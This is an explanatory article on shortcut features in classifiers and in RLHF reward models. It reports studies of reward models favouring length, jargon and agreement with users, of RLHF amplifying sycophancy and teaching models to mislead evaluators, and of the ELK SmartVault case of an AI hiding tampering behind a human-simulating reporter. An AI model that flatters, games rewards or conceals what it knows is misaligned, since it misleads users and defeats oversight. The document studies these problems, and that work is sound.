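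DFR, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender reused training images to give every method the same data, whereas DFR's inventors recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen. In most tests, the network already classified all 32 images correctly, which left almost no loss for adjusting the last layer. DFR did best on the follicles, where it had 372 images and the network had initially misclassified 18.4% of them. Developers normally use Group DRO from the start of training, but here it also started from networks that had already fitted their training data. The study therefore shows how well these methods repair already trained networks when data are scarce, and it doesn't give a general ranking.

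Having so few exceptions also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Accuracy on a group of two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky answer can change which settings a developer chooses. Delzer and Bender found that the settings that looked best in validation were often not the best on the test images.

They then repeated the tests without giving the methods the true group labels. They found the groups using Lapuschkin and colleagues' technique of clustering relevance maps. The technique produced usable labels in only five of the nine cases. In one of those five, only 20% of the images it assigned to a minority group belonged there.

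### Human importance maps

People can also mark which parts of a picture a network should use. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used maps from an online game in which a player reveals parts of a picture until a partner recognises the object. The maps cover 196,499 ImageNet pictures and show how often people chose each pixel.

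They first compared these maps with the pixels to which 84 networks were most sensitive. A score of 100% means a network agrees with people as well as two groups of people agree with each other. The best network, DenseNet-121, scored 38%, and scores declined as accuracy rose further. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Only half of the networks predicted people's maps better than a single average map, which mostly marks the centre of the picture. Thirteen of the networks had been trained to withstand noise or adversarial examples, and none of these scored above 38%.

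This trend comes from ImageNet networks up to 2022 and may not hold for later models. In Burgert and colleagues' suppression test, for example, the CLIP model matched people most closely. Fel and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks may have improved partly by exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet, but they did not test this.

Their remedy, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

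λ₁·Σ ‖z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(φ))⁺‖ + log-loss + λ₂·Σ θ².

Here g is the network's map, the gradient of its score with respect to each pixel, and φ is the human map. P_i shrinks a map to the i-th of several scales, z rescales it to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only the positive values. The penalty therefore compares where the most important areas lie, regardless of the gradients' overall size. The last term is ordinary weight decay. The map penalty is not applied to pictures without a human map.

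A vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4 points. Three other networks also agreed more with people, although one of them gained almost no accuracy. Higher agreement was expected, since the penalty trains the network to match human maps. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. As the experimenters revealed more of the picture, the harmonized transformer's accuracy followed people's more closely than the ordinary transformer's did. But the experimenters had used human maps to decide which parts to reveal first, which favours a network trained to use those parts.

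*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) later applied the harmonizer to six networks and called it a partial solution. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) explains that such maps show which parts of an image a model relies on but not what it detects there, so a harmonized network may still use different features from people. People also can't draw useful maps for tasks they can't do, such as telling a man's retina from a woman's.

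### Who names the intended feature

When the cow and the grass always occur together, the training data can't show which of them the developer wants the classifier to detect. All the methods in this section therefore need a person to supply that information. For adversarial training, the developer lists the changes that should not matter. For group DRO and DFR, someone has to label the shortcut, and for the harmonizer, people mark the parts of each picture that they consider important.

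Just Train Twice and the memorisation-guided method replace the person's statement with an assumption that the intended feature is the slower one to learn. This assumption can be wrong. If the task is to sort fruit by ripeness and colour is the right feature to use, the first network will probably learn colour quickly. Its remaining errors will tend to be on mislabelled examples and odd photographs, and Just Train Twice will give those more weight when training the second network.

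Exceptions in the training data can also steer a classifier toward the intended feature, but only if their labels follow that feature. In the fake-news collection that Verma examined, the labels follow the publisher. If a classifier sometimes failed to recognise an article's publisher, giving more weight to its errors would train it to recognise publishers better but teach it nothing about truth.

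A developer who names one shortcut may overlook others. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone must already know about the shortcut to choose the groups for a validation set. Delzer and Bender built their blond-hair data so that gender would be the shortcut, but when they clustered the relevance maps, the pictures were often grouped by background colour instead. Balancing the hair data by gender might not have made background colour any less useful to the network. In the tissue slides, clustering revealed a black bar that happened to appear in only one class.

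## What happens when the label is a person's judgement of an AI's answer?

Developers of language models also train classifiers on people's judgements of answers. Raters often read a question with two answers and pick the one they think is better, and a classifier called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model relies on a shortcut feature, the language model learns to produce that feature.

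### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model gives each answer to a question Q a single number, r. The usual way to turn two scores into a prediction is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(Q, A) − r(Q, B)),

where σ(u) is again 1/(1 + e^(−u)). If A scores 1 higher than B, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 73%, and if it scores 2 higher, the chance is 88%. Training minimises the log-loss of the raters' actual choices. When the rater picks A, a lead of 2 for A costs 0.127 nats and a lead of 2 for B costs 2.127.

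As in other standard training, the loss does not depend on why a person chose a label, so a reward model that responds to length can have the same loss as one that responds to correctness. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, so the data may not show which features are shortcuts.

Suppose that raters always pick the better answer and ignore length, but the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model that recognised quality perfectly would not improve by using length. But suppose the model's estimate of quality favours the better answer in only 75% of pairs, with errors independent of length. The lowest log-loss it can reach with that estimate alone is 0.562 nats. Using length as well lowers the loss to 0.415 nats and raises accuracy from 75% to 80%.

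The log-odds rule gives length a weight of ln 4 = 1.39 and estimated quality a weight of ln 3 = 1.10, so length decides whenever the two disagree. The reward model therefore misjudges every pair in which the shorter answer is better, although no rater preferred an answer for its length. A language model trained on this reward can raise its score by adding words. Once all its answers are long, length no longer predicts quality, so the training itself has caused a distribution shift.

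### Measurements of length, formatting and agreement

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how much real reward models rely on such features. The study used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Because rewriting also changes other things, the model then rewrote each altered answer to undo the change, and the study compared the two rewritten versions. It used 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

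The models tested were four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, and three commercial language models acting as judges. Across all the features, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

The training data explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon is a weak cue in these data, so the reward models probably favor it partly because of other features that tend to accompany it.

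List formatting is harder to call a shortcut, because people mostly preferred lists too. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs. The reward models' preference for agreeable answers was also close to people's, but the commercial judges preferred these answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

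Newer reward models don't always favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared wrong answers, which averaged 184 words, with correct answers that were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477). An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually preferred it when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded than when it was concise. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

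Fein and colleagues also measured agreement with the user. They kept only questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. If the suggestion had no effect, the first column of the table would be 0% and the second 100%.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a correct user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
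| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The older model sided with wrong and correct users about equally often, which suggests that any user opinion disrupted its judgement. The AllenAI model's behaviour fits the idea of a shortcut better, since it nearly always followed correct users and followed wrong ones more than half the time.

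Fein and colleagues reduced the length effect by finding the direction in the model's last layer that separates padded from concise answers and removing it. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method failed for agreement, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. The researchers conclude that agreement is entangled with useful signals inside the reward models.

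### Training a language model against the reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a reward of this kind changes a language model's behaviour. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal result gives each answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)·e^(β·r(y)),

where π_base is the original model and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 higher than every correcting one. With β = 2, the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.25·e² = 1.85, so the trained model agrees 65% of the time. If the agreeing answers score 1 lower instead, agreement drops to about 3%.

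They also traced the reward gap back to the raters. The effect of weak optimisation depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can favour one kind of answer even when most comparisons favour the other. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. The reward then slightly favours correction, because one strongly preferred correction outweighs many mild preferences for agreement. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit the raters' preferences exactly.

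Shapira and colleagues measured the gap using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A model trained with RLHF also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the corresponding model before RLHF. This comparison is less informative than the selection test, which shows that selecting answers by reward can make agreement more or less common, depending on the reward.

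People's approval can also rise without any gain in correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports this for question answering and programming, where evaluators accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF. In question answering, they were also more often completely certain that a wrong answer was right. When the researchers trained on the reward they actually wanted, correctness improved and evaluators were misled far less, so the problem came from the original reward.

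Penalising a known shortcut, such as writing longer answers, can reduce its use but make other problems worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model of about three billion parameters on a reward from which they subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word). They did four training runs at each λ value of 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose from 0 to 8, answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

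Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models already favour confident answers. Fein and colleagues found such a preference. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Shorter answers may also have left the language model less room to work out the answer, which would reduce trivia accuracy even without a second shortcut.

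Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers would not reveal this problem. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a successful correction and a harmful one can get identical scores on such a set, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on which answers the language model produces after training, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence and agreement on those answers. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was published with enough of this evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another.

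### Pairs that are tied on quality

Developers can make a shortcut feature useless by adding comparisons to the training data, instead of penalising the feature. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) do this in *Selective Tie Learning* with ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in the shortcut feature. For length, a tie could be an answer and a padded copy of it. A coin toss decides which of the two is labelled the winner.

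In the example with length and quality, the longer answer would still win 80% of new ordinary comparisons. When the two answers are equally good, the longer one wins only half the time, because length predicts the winner only through its correlation with quality.

If the model scores one answer m higher than the other, the average loss on the tie is

−½·[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

This loss is lowest, at 0.693 nats, when m is zero, and rises to 1.127 at m = 2. Its gradient with respect to the model's weights is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is 0.76 at m = 2 but only 0.10 at m = 0.2. Training on a tie therefore has no effect if the model already gives both answers equal scores.

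Moya and colleagues first trained a model on the ordinary comparisons, then selected the ties with the largest score differences and trained a new model on both. This selection only requires running the model on each tie. They also tested a method that needs more computation, which estimates how much each tie would reduce reliance on the shortcut. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that choosing the largest score differences is the best selection rule that uses only those differences.

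One test used a small neural reward model and artificial features, and reversed the shortcut's link to the preferred answer in the test data. With 500 selected ties, both methods gave accuracy about 7.5 percentage points higher than 500 random ties did, and also higher than 1,500 random ties.

The method also helped a language model of about one billion parameters. On a hotel recommendation task, training with 500 ties selected by score difference gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for random ties. On a task where the number of emojis was the shortcut, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties. In all these tests, the experimenters knew the shortcut and could change it without affecting quality. Removing emojis is easy, but making an answer more agreeable without changing what it claims is much harder. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties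 for natural data.

### Reporting the facts or predicting a person's answer

A tie requires someone to know that two answers are equally good. The hardest case is when people can't judge the answers at all. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

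Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, but to predict it, the AI would probably have to represent the tampering in its internal computation. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on simple situations where they are confident of the answer.

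Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator finds the diamond's location in the AI's internal representation and expresses it in human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. When people are right, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, just as a classifier that uses the cow can have the same loss as one that uses the grass. They differ when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there.

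Labelling mistakes give the human simulator an advantage over the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 situations and are fooled in 20 of them. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels, but the translator matches only 980. If the translator can't identify which labels are wrong, its average log-loss can't fall below 0.098 nats, while the simulator's can approach zero. Better optimisation therefore favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because both would fit the labels equally well even if the labels were perfect.

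A reward model is meant to predict people's choices, so predicting what a rater would approve of is what it is trained to do. The SmartVault argument extends the problem to a model that has better information than its raters and could report it.

### Attempts to favour the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues propose ways to favour the direct translator, then look for a conceivable case in which each would fail:

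- Penalise complexity. A simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a dictionary between the AI's concepts and people's. But the dictionary could become longer than the model of a person if the AI's picture of the world is very large and detailed.
- Penalise computing time. The translator can reuse conclusions that the AI has already reached. But simulating a person may still be cheaper if the training questions are easy enough.
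- Improve the labels. One person operates the vault, tries to fool the others and then labels what really happened. But a reporter could reason as well as any person could and still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands.

The first proposal would strengthen simplicity bias, which helps only if the intended feature is the simpler one.

Some entries in ARC's later prize competition for new proposals suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, since a human simulator uses only the predicted video. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers vary with the internal state without reporting what the AI has worked out.

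ARC rejects a proposal if it fails in a single conceivable case, so these counterexamples show only that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work, not that training would produce a human simulator in practice. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

Christiano and colleagues describe two common replies. Some researchers expect a reporter trained on easy questions to answer hard ones honestly too, because the AI has already worked out what is happening and translating that may be the most natural solution. Others think people can manage with weaker AIs, on tasks broken into parts that people can check, until those AIs help find a better method. Both replies depend on how real systems turn out, and neither makes the labels favour an honest reporter.

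Christiano and colleagues recommend that anyone who has to act without a solution train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A human simulator would not report tampering that people can't see, so even one warning deserves attention. This reasoning fails if developers train the reporters to disagree or to raise alarms.

### What experiments have tested

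Researchers have tested parts of the argument on existing language models, including the assumption that a model can contain a correct answer it does not give. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which linear classifiers recovered correct answers from a model's internal activations even though its output was wrong. People could check what the classifiers had found because they knew the correct answers, but this check would not work for tampering that nobody can detect.

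Experiments in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one test whether the stronger model can avoid copying its labeller's mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 results in which the stronger model corrected some of these mistakes without seeing the true answers. This counts against the idea that training always leads to exact imitation of the labeller. But the stronger model also copied some of the mistakes. Harris and colleagues expect this to happen with systematic errors, such as a preference for agreement, because a simple rule that reproduces them lowers the loss a lot.

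Their own method is to tell the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, then describe a perfectly strict evaluator when the model is in use. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and wrongly accepting it earned s points, where s was between 0.5 and 1.5 and the prompt described it. After training, the researchers described an evaluator with an s of zero. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions and 47.6% after training with shuffled descriptions. Results varied widely between training runs, and three of the nine showed no real improvement.

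The experiment is much easier than the SmartVault problem. Whenever s was below 1, the honest answer earned more, so the model had already received a reward for honesty under the stricter evaluators. If s was spread evenly over its range, accepting and rejecting a wrong sum earned the same on average, which would explain why training without descriptions left the model close to its original rate of 47.4%. The researchers could also calculate every reward because they knew the correct sums, whereas nobody could supply such rewards for tampering that people cannot detect.
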